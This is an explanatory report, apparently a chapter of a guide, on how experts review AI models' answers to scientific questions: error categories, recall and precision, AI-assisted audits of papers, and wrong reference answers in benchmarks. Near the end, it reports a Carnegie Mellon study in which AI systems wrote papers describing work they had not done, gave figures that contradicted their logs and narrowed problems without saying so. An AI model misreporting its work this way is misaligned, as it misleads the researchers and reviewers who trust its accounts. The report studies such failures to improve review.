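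The types of error varied with the type of question. When scientists asked how a study had been carried out, 44% of the recorded errors were omissions. Invented content was most common in answers to questions asking for critical evaluation, where it made up 15% of the errors. An organiser who uses only short factual questions because they are easy to grade will therefore get a distorted picture of the model's errors.

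### What the reviewer should record

Marking an answer "wrong" is enough to compute an error rate, but not to correct the model. Martin-Boyle and colleagues developed a more informative way to describe errors, using 68 questions and answers. Two scientists wrote the questions about their own papers, so they knew what the answers should be, and then commented on each answer. They and a model developer gave each fault a short label, and the whole team, which included a third scientist, sorted the labels into 20 error patterns in seven categories.

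| Category | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | The model gave differences of under 2% and up to 16%, where the paper had a range of 1% to 14%. |
| Hallucination | The model cited table 19 in a paper with four tables. |
| Incomplete answer | The model discussed computing costs but left out the exponential growth that caused them. |
| Question interpretation | Asked how diffractive optics are made, the model described their properties and uses. |
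| Synthesis issue | The model discussed several papers one by one when asked to trace how a topic had developed across them. |
| Formatting issue | The model used the wrong mathematical symbols in an otherwise broadly accurate explanation. |
| System failure | The model replied that a paper did not specify a microphone design, although the paper's purpose was to explain it. |

An answer can belong to more than one category. Separating incorrect answers from incomplete ones is especially useful, since a false number has to be corrected and a missing condition added. The category for misread questions covers errors that a fact-checker could easily miss. The scientist who had asked about diffractive optics said that nothing in the reply was wrong, but that it didn't answer the question. GPT-5's physics test had a similar fault.

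The team then tested the categories with 10 more scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center. Each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers, commented freely on the answers, and then reviewed them again with a checklist based on the categories. All seven categories came up in the free comments. With the checklist, the scientists noticed more errors, particularly faulty citations, which few had thought to check. The second round also revealed new kinds of hallucination, such as invented equations, so a review form should leave room for faults that its designers didn't foresee.

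Experts and developers can describe the same error in different ways. In one case, the model was asked how engineers had tested a set of microphones before putting it into regular use. It described a deployment in which 8 of 185 microphones needed replacing. The expert called the answer accurate but incomplete, because it left out the main early test, which had taught the engineers most of what they needed to improve the equipment. The expert labelled the error "incomplete answer" and "chronological", while the developer labelled it "lacks detail" and "crucial information missing".

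Both descriptions are fair, but they lead to different corrections. Going by the labels, the developer might give the model more text or ask for a longer answer, but a longer answer could add details about the later deployment and still leave out the early test. The expert's feedback identifies the missing event, where it belongs in the sequence and why it matters.

The pattern extended beyond this one case. Of the 49 labels the group first came up with, the experts and the developer both used 20, only the developer used 14, and only the experts used 15. The labels only the developer used included "missed information from table" and "referenced wrong equation", which help locate a fault in the software. Those only the experts used included "vague" and "misleading in important way", which describe the effect on a reader. A review form needs both kinds of description, and it may take two people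 to fill it in.

Reviewers should also note where an error begins. When asked about "BVI noise" from a helicopter rotor, the model interpreted BVI as "boundary value problem" instead of "blade vortex interaction", then discussed the wrong type of sound source for several paragraphs. A reviewer who marked each false sentence separately would record many errors, although most may come from that single misreading. If the reviewer notes the misread abbreviation, whoever corrects the model can start there.

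The categories describe what is wrong with an answer but not how confident the model was. To study high-confidence errors, a record also needs the model's stated confidence, whether it hedged, and whether it repeats the answer when asked again. The record should include the exact prompt and model version, because the same question may get a different answer next month. It should also include the reason the answer was chosen, since someone could otherwise mistake the 30 errors from the disagreement filter for a random sample.

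The fault rates in the NASA study are weak evidence about frontier models, because the answers came from Mixtral-8x7B, a fairly small open model. The researchers chose it so they could run it on their own computers and trace each failure to its source. Newer models probably invent fewer table numbers. The fault categories will probably stay useful longer, because they describe ways an answer can fail a reader who needs it.

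The scientists found the checklist of more than 30 questions tiring to use. Software can reduce the work by automatically saving the prompt, model version and confidence, and by checking whether cited papers exist. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest automating some of the checks for citations, page numbers and notation. The expert then has more time for faults that take knowledge of the field to spot, such as a missed main point or a plausible explanation of the wrong mechanism.

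## How well experts catch errors, alone and with AI help

A qualified reviewer can read a scientific text carefully and still miss most of its errors. In a well-known test, medical reviewers found about three in ten of the serious errors that researchers had planted. The best current models find far more, but they also report errors that aren't there, and it often takes an expert to tell which reports are right. Most of the evidence comes from reviews of papers rather than chatbot answers, but the task is similar because both involve finding errors in a confident technical text.

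### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds. Precision is the share of the reviewer's flags that are right.

recall = errors found / all errors present

precision = errors found / all passages flagged

Suppose an answer contains 10 errors, and a reviewer flags 8 passages, 6 of them correctly. Recall is 6/10, or 60%, and precision is 6/8, or 75%. A reviewer could get perfect recall by flagging every sentence, or very high precision by flagging only the most blatant mistake, so both figures are needed to judge how well a reviewer did.

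Precision also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 5% of right ones. If 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the reviewer flags 180 wrong answers and 35 right ones, for a precision of 84%. If only 50 are wrong, the reviewer flags 30 wrong answers and about 48 right ones, and precision falls below 40%. As models make fewer errors, developers should expect false alarms to make up a larger share of reviewers' flags, even if the reviewers are just as skilled.

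Precision is fairly easy to measure, because someone can check each flag. Recall is harder, because it requires a full list of the errors, including those nobody noticed. Researchers get around this by planting errors themselves.

### Planted errors in medical papers

In 2008 the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine* published a test of 607 peer reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The researchers took three reports of randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients get a treatment. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* explains that they removed the authors' names and other identifying details, then inserted errors such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients. *Keep calm and carry on* reports nine major and five minor errors. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, and on average they found 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major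 errors.

Ruslan Rust's research group extended the test to 15 language models in 2026. According to Geekweek Interia's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?*, the weakest model found 53% of the planted errors, the best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%, and humans found 27%. Opus 5.5 found up to 99% on more recent papers, so its high score probably wasn't due to having seen the 2008 material in training. The models took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes to check a paper, while human reviewers in a trial at the same journal spent nearly two hours on each.

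The 27% figure is better evidence of how many errors normal peer review catches than of how many an expert could find if told to look for all of them. The human reviewers were advising an editor. Nobody asked them to list every error, and they did not know that the papers contained planted ones. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw can recommend rejection and stop reading. The reviewers found nearly three major errors on average, so they did not all stop at the first, but many may have stopped once they had enough to reject the paper.

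The objection does not affect the models' scores, but those scores measure only recall, so a model that listed enough complaints would also find most of the planted errors.

Training may not improve human reviewers' work much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomised trials with 616 reviewers. Workshops, self-study, mentoring and feedback from editors had no clear effect on review quality, although results varied considerably between trials. Changing the task may help more, for example by asking reviewers for a complete list of errors or giving them a checklist like the one that helped NASA's scientists notice faulty citations.

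### Naming the flaw

A reviewer can suspect that a solution is wrong without knowing why. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested models separately on detecting errors and describing them. They assembled questions with long worked solutions in subjects including medicine, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. Experts confirmed the correct solutions and marked the errors in the flawed ones. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 then had to decide whether each solution was flawed and, if so, describe the error. Another model judged whether the description matched the expert's.

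The table gives the share of flawed items in which human experts and the best model identified the right error.

| Material | Human experts | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions chosen to be difficult | 34% (one clinician) | 80% |
| Sentences from answers about surgery | 85% (majority of three clinicians) | 82% |
| Sentences from answers about Lojban | 87% (one expert) | 87% |
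| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 60% | 77% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for a wrong reason | 26% | 40% |

The clinician's low score of 34% may understate how well clinicians catch errors, because Recchia and colleagues used several clinicians to decide what the errors were, and one clinician may reasonably describe a fault differently from the others. They suggest that a group would have done better. The surgery result is consistent with this, since three clinicians voting together did about as well as the best model. But the surgery test used different questions and only 39 flawed sentences for the human score, so it can't show how much the voting helped. The table also slightly favours the models, because each row uses the best of eight.

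The last row matters most for reviewers of scientific answers. People and models were both poor at spotting bad reasoning that led to a correct verdict. A reviewer who checks only the final answer will approve such a solution. If developers then train a model on it, the model may learn to repeat the bad reasoning on questions where it leads to a wrong answer.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones but worse at identifying the error. A reviewer with the same weakness would flag the flawed answers but give developers the wrong explanations to train on.

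The science questions had no human score. The best model identified the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. When the researchers gave o3 the correct solution alongside the flawed one, its description of the error matched the expert's 79% of the time. Human reviewers would probably also benefit from a worked solution to compare with, if someone has already checked that it is correct.

### The cost of false alarms

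In May 2025, models were still poor at finding errors in whole papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 published papers with 91 errors that had led to corrections or retractions and that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, so a reader would have to check about 16 of its flags to find one known error. Within four attempts, it found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. SPOT counts any flag outside its list as false, which could make precision look too low if the papers contained other errors. Son and colleagues considered this unlikely after experts examined some of the models' flags.

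*To Err Is Human* (December 2025) describes a checker based on GPT-5 that looks for objective mistakes in AI research papers, such as false statements and claims that do not match the reported results. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 83.2%. This isn't directly comparable with the 6.1% precision on SPOT, because the experts judged each flag on its merits instead of matching it to a list, and the papers came from one field. Still, if an expert takes ten minutes to check a flag, finding a real error takes an average of about 2 hours 44 minutes at 6.1% precision and 12 minutes at 83.2%.

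False alarms were still common in harder material. For *SciReview*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, domain experts wrote research texts and other experts inserted a few errors that looked plausible in context. The errors had to be conceptual, so that a model could not find them by looking up a fact or noticing that two passages contradicted each other. GPT-5.4 found 62% of them on average, but its score fell to 10% under a stricter rule that gave no credit to reviews with a false alarm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45% under that rule, and the experts rated its reviews highest overall.

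The strict rule is harsher than most developers would need, since a review with five correct flags and one false one is still useful. The researchers used several frontier models to select harder errors, so these figures are a poor guide to recall on the errors in a typical paper. But the ranking of the two models shows why it is risky to choose an AI reviewer by recall alone.

### Experts and models writing whole reviews

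Human experts raise false alarms too. *SciReview* reports no human score to compare with GPT-5.4's, but a Harvard study from October 2026 compares experts with Claude Opus 4.8. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that the experts' reviews contained incorrect claims at about three times the rate of the model's reviews.

The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside specialists to comment on drafts before their authors submit them to journals. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. The study used 134 of these reviews, covering 124 papers. Claude reviewed the same papers, once with only the instructions given to the human reviewers and once with a specially written prompt and web search.

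OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews. A review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it in both orders, and the AI review won every pair. The researchers also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, in case GPT-5.5 favored the writing style of other models. Three former journal editors each judged 10 pairs without knowing which review was which (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). They chose the AI review 87% of the time (Times Higher Education, *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*).

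The result is strong evidence that a good model can write a more useful review than a well-paid expert, but it is weaker evidence of how many errors either would catch. Nobody had a list of the errors in these drafts, so the researchers could not compute what share of them a review caught. The instructions were to give constructive advice on everything from theory to presentation, and a review can be helpful on all of these and still miss a fatal mistake. Two other comparisons from 2026 had opposite results. On 119 articles from *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. On 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

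In BioMysteryBench, a set of biology problems, models solved about 30% of the problems that panels of experts could not solve. A reviewer who can't solve a problem can't easily tell whether a model's answer is correct, and the model may sound just as sure when it is wrong. The reviewer then needs either the answer from another source, such as an experiment, or evidence from the model that the reviewer can check.

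### An audit that needed auditing

A November 2026 audit used Claude Opus 5.5 to find 872 "major errors" in astrophysics papers, and published the model's flags before experts had checked them. The published description mentioned 50,000 audited papers, but most got only a basic screening for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, which found very little. Durrett explains that the "major errors" came from a closer look at 659 papers.

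The first item on the list concerns a 2015 paper about the tendency of heavier galaxies to contain a larger share of metals, which in astronomy means all elements heavier than helium. The paper reports that simulations of how this tendency changed over the history of the universe agreed with observations.

Astronomers can't sample the gas in a distant galaxy, so they usually measure the brightness of certain colours of its light and convert the result into an estimate of metal content, using a formula called a calibration. Different calibrations can give noticeably different values for the same galaxy. Opus 5.5 objected that the agreement in the paper relied on mixing calibrations for galaxies from different periods. That sounds like a serious fault, like comparing children's heights when some are in inches and others in centimetres. The model's "correct" version used only one calibration,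 PP04.

Paul Torrey, the astrophysicist who checked the claim, knew that the comparison with units fails. A conversion from inches to centimetres is exact, but these calibrations are all uncertain. Astronomers generally avoid relying on a single one because the resulting numbers would be consistent but might still be wrong. Torrey is an author of one of the papers that criticise the 2015 claim, so he had no obvious motive to defend it.

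The model may well have been right that the calibrations differed, but it wrongly treated this as a major error and proposed a remedy that specialists would consider worse. A reviewer who only checked whether the paper had mixed calibrations would have confirmed the flag, whereas Torrey could reject it because he knew how much the mixing mattered.

This also helps explain why the same model did so well on the medical papers. That test measured how many planted errors a model found, and the errors broke established rules for running a trial. The result of the astrophysics audit depended on how many of the model's flags were right, in a field where researchers have to choose between imperfect methods.

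Torrey's few checks aren't enough to estimate the audit's precision, but experts could estimate the share of false alarms to within about 10 percentage points by checking 100 entries drawn at random. Checking all 872 entries would take 436 hours at half an hour each, and Durrett complains that people on the project have so far had to spend time correcting the AI's errors instead of the other way around.

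A similar dispute broke out in economics. An anonymous auditor used AI tools to examine 138 papers by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whose work on inequality has influenced debates about taxing the rich. Pielke reports in *The Coming Replication Revolution* that the auditor listed 147 serious problems, classing 53 as defects and 94 as contested choices. Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job". Separating defects from contested choices is still a good idea, and the complaint about galaxy calibrations would have been a contested choice.

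An example from mathematics is more encouraging. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen papers in his areas of interest. The AI flagged a mistake in five, and he confirmed all five. One was his own 2023 paper, whose last section contained a calculation he had doubted for some time. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of one theorem described certain transformations incorrectly.

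Five correct flags out of five is a small sample. A tool whose flags were right 70% of the time would get the same result about one time in six. Castillo-Ramirez also can't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers. But a mathematician can usually settle whether a step in a proof is valid, and he checked every flag before he published the result.

### What makes reviewers miss errors

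Reviewers rarely have time to check everything. Malinowski (2026) says in *ai reviewer* that they usually skim a paper, spot-check some of it and look closely only at claims that "smell funny". This is a sensible use of limited time when bad work tends to look bad. A student who misunderstands a theory will often misuse its terms, and an experienced reader will notice.

Language models weaken that signal because their writing can be just as polished when they misapply a theory as when they apply it correctly. GPT-4o's misuse of upwinding in the wind-tunnel test is an example. An organiser can reduce the risk of missing such errors by telling reviewers which steps to work through regardless of how they look, or by choosing some steps at random.

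Experts also defer to AI advice. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 experiment in which 225 physicians read cases about patients in neurological intensive care, with AI advice attached. For some decisions, the researchers steered the advice toward a harmful option. The physicians made a harmful choice in 49.4% of those decisions, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only 2 of the 225 noticed the manipulation.

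The advice was deliberately misleading, so this was close to a worst case, and ordinary model errors may be easier to catch. The two percentages also don't show what the physicians would have done without advice. But the experiment casts doubt on the common assumption that a qualified person will catch a model's mistake simply because they make the final decision. The physicians were responsible for treating a patient, not for assessing the AI. A reviewer whose only job is to find errors should be more suspicious, though the study did not test this.

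Experts can also mistake correct answers for errors. Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist in Hangzhou, noticed that an AI model's predicted boiling points kept disagreeing with a widely used reference database. According to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*, he assumed that the AI was wrong until he checked the original literature and found that the errors were in the database.

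Finally, some errors can't be found in the text. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems set by specialists from US national laboratories. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that 114 of the 135 resulting papers had integrity defects. According to Inc. Russia, most of these papers described work that the system had not done. Some papers contained figures that contradicted the system's logs, and in 21 cases the system had narrowed the problem without disclosing it.

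A reviewer who reads only the finished paper has almost no chance of noticing that a reported figure differs from the one in the log. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, produced 11 out of 15 papers without integrity defects, while six of the nine systems produced no such papers. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which may have raised its score. Human scientists agreed with its assessments of scientific quality only about two thirds of the time.

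Reviewers therefore need the code, data and logs as well as the answer. In another 2026 study, 936 AI agents carried out research and reviewed one another's work. Running the code and checking the data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they saw only the text, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*. Likewise, if a chatbot gives a result without its working, a reviewer can check it only by deriving it again or finding it in a reliable source.

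### AI critiques as an aid

Giving the expert a second model's critique of the answer can reduce many of these weaknesses. The model can read every line in a few minutes, which leaves the expert more time to decide whether its criticisms are right. In a survey of 733 researchers who had submitted papers to ICML 2026, reported by Qazinform, 35% said a Google tool had identified errors in their manuscripts, and 31% said its comments had led them to run more experiments.

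It is harder to tell whether an expert with AI help does better than either alone, because few experiments test all three. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people answered exam and reading-comprehension questions while talking to a model. They did better than people alone and better than the model alone. But the experiment tested answering questions rather than finding errors. The model was also much weaker than today's, so people who could improve on its answers may have little to add to a current model's.

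In a much larger experiment, a randomised trial covering about 20,000 reviews, James Zou of Stanford University and his collaborators gave human reviewers AI assistance. In Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), Zou concludes that AI is very good at spotting gaps but that people are still needed for judgement calls. This fits the astrophysics case, where the model spotted a difference in method and Torrey judged how much it mattered.

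Having an expert check a model's flags can raise precision but lower recall. Suppose a set of answers contains 100 errors, and a model flags 90 of them along with 30 correct passages. Its recall is 90% and its precision is 75%. An expert then checks all 120 flags, accepts 81 of the 90 real errors and rejects 24 of the 30 false alarms. Precision rises to 93%, but recall drops to 81% because the expert dismissed nine real errors. If the expert also finds 3 of the 10 errors that the model missed, recall recovers only to 84%.

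Whether adding expert review improves on the model alone depends on how the flags will be used. If developers use them to train a model, false flags would teach it to abandon correct answers, so the higher precision may be worth missing some real errors. The model's longer list may be better for warning users about possible mistakes. If the expert rejects a third of the real errors instead of a tenth, the combination finds far fewer errors than the model alone.

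A reviewer who reads the model's critique before judging the answer may check only the parts it mentions, and so miss the same errors as the model. It seems safer for the reviewer to write down a judgement first. This takes longer, but it preserves the chance that the reviewer and the model will notice different errors. It also lets the organisers see how often the critique changes the reviewer's mind, and whether those changes are improvements.

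Organisers can test whether reviewers defer to the model by adding a few false criticisms to its critiques. If reviewers accept most of them, their approval adds little to the model's judgement. Organisers can also plant errors that the critique doesn't mention. A reviewer who finds none of these is probably relying on the critique instead of checking the text.

To be easy to check, the critique should also identify the exact step that fails, the reason it fails, and a source or calculation that would settle the matter. A vague objection such as "The statistical analysis is questionable" could take an hour to investigate, while an objection to one line of a proof may take a few minutes. Pielke suggests having a second AI check the first one's work before the human researcher sees it. That should remove some careless false alarms, but it won't reliably catch mistakes that both models share,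 so an expert still needs to check a random sample of the flags the second model discards.

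## Settling the right answer when experts err or disagree

An expert who says a model is wrong can be mistaken, and the expert's answer often becomes the reference answer. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly and confidently appears to have made a high-confidence error, and training on the reference answer teaches the model the expert's mistake. Several well-known tests written by experts turned out to contain many wrong reference answers.

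### How a hard test collects wrong answers

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions by nearly 1,000 specialists. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organised it. Each contributor supplied a question, an answer and an explanation, and the organisers kept only questions that leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and o1, had failed.

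This filter selects for wrong reference answers as well as hard questions, because when the reference is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail and the question passes. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. If every attempt was a separate question and 3% had wrong reference answers, about 2,100 questions would be flawed. Nearly all of them would pass, because a model could match the reference only by making the same mistake, and they would make up about 16% of the 13,000. Some attempts were probably retries, so the real effect may have been smaller.

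Human experts then reviewed the questions and mainly judged whether each one followed the guidelines. The organisers did not expect them to check each explanation in full.

In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research, checked the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published papers. It concluded that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's organisers reviewed a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions and found an expert disagreement rate of about 18%. They estimated a rate of 15.4% for the whole public set.

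Much of the gap between 29% and 18% seems to come from how each side counted objections. The organisers used several reviewers and let the question's author reply. When they counted every question to which a single expert objected, their figure rose from 18% to 25%. They report that one reviewer sometimes settled a question by knowing of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. They also argue that outside reviewers misread some multiple-choice questions, which asked for the most plausible of the listed options rather than an answer that would be correct without them.

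Counting an answer as wrong whenever a single reviewer objects exaggerates the error rate. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of sound answers, three independent reviewers will raise at least one objection to 14% of them. But discussion with the contributor who wrote the answer can bias the estimate downward. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and co-authorship of the paper, so contributors had reasons to defend their answers. Some answers also rest on a contributor's own laboratory experience, which other experts may be unable to confirm, and this makes them poor references even if they are true.

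In a separate check of the physics questions, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 that required several steps of physical reasoning and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer, a rate close to the lower figure.

Errors at this rate also distort measurements of confidence. Suppose a model answers every question correctly with 99% confidence. On a test where 18% of the reference answers are wrong, it would score 82% and look overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.17.

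### Repairing Humanity's Last Exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to check and repair the whole test. They work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Outside experts first judged the question, the answer and the explanation separately. Several models then attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts weighed all the evidence. A question passed only if there was positive evidence that both its wording and its answer were sound.

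Only 668 questions passed unchanged. For each question that looked repairable, two independent teams of experts each proposed a correction, and models generated others. The in-house experts then chose among these corrections or combined them, producing 1,143 repaired questions. The other 689 remained uncertain.

Some of the 1,143 repairs changed only the explanation or the notation, so not every repair corrected a wrong answer. The models' scores allow a rough estimate of the serious cases. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on text questions whose wording or answer had changed, and from 33% to 43% on all text questions. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they made up about a quarter of all text questions.

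One repaired question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts tokens and another accepts or rejects them. It asked what share of the drafted tokens would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was less than 1, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two jobs. The experts changed it to exactly 1, which is what the theory gives. The original reasoning was fair for real hardware, but the question was about the algorithm, and a model that confidently answered "1" would have been marked wrong under the original answer.

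When the experts repaired defective questions, every model's average stated confidence rose, by between 1.8 and 11.1 percentage points depending on the model. Missing or contradictory information had presumably made the models less sure. Unusually low confidence could therefore help reviewers find badly worded questions.

The model never sees the reference answer, so its confidence can't help experts find a wrong one. If a question is clearly worded but its reference answer is wrong, the model can be right and confident, and the grader will record a high-confidence error. After the repairs, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 points on the changed questions, but only from 45 to 36 on the full set of text questions. Faulty questions therefore explain some of the model's apparent overconfidence, but probably not most of it.

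These gains may be slightly overstated. Models helped to identify and repair the questions, which could have favoured answers that models tend to give. The experts made the final decisions, but they had seen the models' suggestions.

### FrontierMath

Expert reviewers can miss errors even in mathematics, where answers should be easiest to settle because a valid proof leaves nothing to dispute. The research organisation Epoch AI built the FrontierMath test with more than 60 mathematicians, and other mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

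In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were right but had people check them before changing the scores. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new version released on 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%). Epoch removed 7 of the 50 hardest problems but only 5 of the other 300.

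The second reviewers had probably missed most of the errors. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers said that the problems he saw were outside his area and that he had no idea how to solve them. A reviewer in that position can judge whether a solution looks reasonable but may be unable to work it out independently. The 5% and 42% figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch added problems after 2024 and the 42% may include less serious faults, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large rise.

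Before the audit, Epoch AI had already found faults in two of the hardest problems while testing GPT-5.2 on them. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved both but received no credit until Epoch corrected the scores.

### Is the model wrong, or the reference?

When a model disagrees with a reference answer, the chance that the reference is at fault depends on how accurate each of them is. Suppose that 90% of the reference answers are right, that the model's errors are independent of errors in the references, and that two wrong answers are never the same. The model and the reference then agree only when both are right, so

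chance that the reference is wrong, given a disagreement = (1 − r) / (1 − r·m)

where r is the share of reference answers that are right and m is the share of the model's answers that are right. The table shows what to expect from 1,000 questions.

| | Model right 80% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reference right, model wrong | 180 | 45 |
| Reference wrong, model right | 80 | 95 |
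| Both wrong | 20 | 5 |
| All disagreements | 280 | 145 |
| Share with a wrong reference | 36% | 69% |

A reviewer who always sides with the reference answer will be right in about two out of three disagreements with the weaker model, but in fewer than one in three with the stronger model, even though the reference answers are no worse. As models improve, reviewers looking for model errors will therefore increasingly find errors in the answer key.

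Always replacing the reference with the model's answer would also be a mistake, because the stronger model is wrong in about a third of its disagreements with the reference (50 of 145).

The calculation assumes that errors in the model's answers are independent of errors in the reference answers, which is often false. An expert and a model may both have learned an error from the same textbook. Suppose the stronger model still makes 45 errors on the 900 questions with sound references, but gives the same wrong answer as the reference on 40 of the 100 questions with faulty ones. There are then only 105 disagreements, of which 60, or 57%, involve a wrong reference. The other 40 wrong references cause no disagreement, so a reviewer who looks only at disagreements will miss them.

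Models can also share errors. *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (2026) gives an example from materials science, where the models predict the properties of alloys instead of text. The paper identifies cases where the models jointly contradicted a standard database, then checks them against a second database. The second database agreed with the first, against all the models, in 11% to 16% of these cases, depending on the method for matching materials. Agreement among models is a good reason to check a reference value, but it doesn't prove that the value is wrong.

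### Boiling points copied for a century

Reference works share errors too, because they copy from one another. Sebastian Pios found wrong boiling points in a chemistry database that dates back more than 75 years. Qazinform reports that some of the wrong values came from measurements made about a century ago, which later reference works had repeated. Pios's AI model also exposed a typing error in an older paper.

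A chemist who checked the database against a modern handbook might have found the same number in both and concluded that the model was wrong. The two sources would have looked independent, but both would have relied on the same bad measurement. Pios settled the matter by going back to the original papers.

Chemists had used this approach before large language models existed. *Corrected values for boiling points and enthalpies of vaporization of elements*, from 2011, builds on a method that used small neural networks to look for errors in handbooks. The method revealed variations of 10% to 900% in tables of the properties of chemical elements. If these tables contain errors, organisers should not treat a handbook value as settled just because it is in print.

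### Choosing which references to recheck

Experts can't rework every reference answer, but they can use the pattern of models' answers to decide where to start. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes a method for this developed by Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong of Stanford University. They collected many models' answers to each question and used statistics from educational testing theory to find questions that unusually many models failed. A language model then examined these questions and explained what might be wrong with them, and human experts made the final check.

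Across nine tests, 84% of the flagged questions were faulty. At that rate, experts who could review only 50 flagged questions would confirm faults in 42. According to *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), the method needs only about a minute of computing time for a test of 1,000 questions.

As in Sánchez's test, some faults were in the grading, such as rejecting "5 dollars" where the reference answer was "$5". Faulty questions can change how models rank. On one test, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second from the top after the corrections.

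The method can have high precision and still miss most of the faults. The Stanford paper reports that no single method detected every faulty question. A wrong reference answer is especially likely to go undetected when it matches a mistake common among models, because the models will seem to do well on that question.

Organisers can catch some of these cases by also checking questions that models appear to get right. *BioEVAL* (2026) tested 21 models on 380 multiple-choice bioengineering questions. Its organisers then asked experts to review the 20 questions that the fewest models had got right and 20 that every model had got right. They included the second group mainly because such questions may not help distinguish between models, but reviewing them can also reveal errors that the models share with the answer key. The reviewers belonged to the groups that had written the test, and some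 may have known whose questions they were judging, so outside reviewers would have been more independent.

### A procedure for settling answers

The following procedure addresses the failures in these audits.

1. A reviewer works out the answer without seeing the model's answer or the existing reference. This is blind recomputation.
2. A second reviewer does the same without seeing the first reviewer's work.
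3. If their answers differ, a third expert compares the two derivations and decides between them, or rejects both.
4. The reviewers cite primary evidence for the final answer, such as the original measurement, a proof or a calculation that others can run.
5. If the evidence does not settle the matter, they label the question "disputed". If the question lacks the information needed for a single answer, they label it "cannot be answered".

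Reviewers should work blind because it is hard to judge an answer independently after reading it. The physicians who followed harmful AI advice showed this. A reviewer who starts from the reference answer may look for reasons it is right. The question's author can supply evidence to the third expert but shouldn't have a vote.

Suppose each reviewer only judges whether an answer is right or wrong, and is wrong on 10% of answers, independently of the others. The first two will both be wrong on 1% of answers and will disagree on 18%. If a third expert with the same error rate settles the disagreements, the final error rate is 1% + 18% × 10% = 2.8%, compared with 10% for one reviewer. Each answer needs 2.18 reviews on average, so the procedure costs a little over twice as much as a single review.

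The errors will fall this far only if they are independent. If all three experts learned the same false value as students, they will agree on it. Requiring primary evidence protects against this, and choosing reviewers from different research groups may help. For problems that take days, full recomputation may cost too much. An organiser can instead have models work out the answer and ask the experts to examine the first step where a model's solution departs from the original. This is less independent than a blind solution, but FrontierMath's history suggests it can be better than asking a second mathematician to read the solution through.

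With these two labels, reviewers don't have to invent a verdict. In the physics review of Humanity's Last Exam, three questions described an imaginary universe but did not specify its rules precisely enough to give a unique answer. Those belong under "cannot be answered", and a model should explain what is missing. For a disputed question, a model should describe the disagreement. In either case, a model that gives one answer with 95% confidence is overconfident, even if its answer matches the old reference answer.

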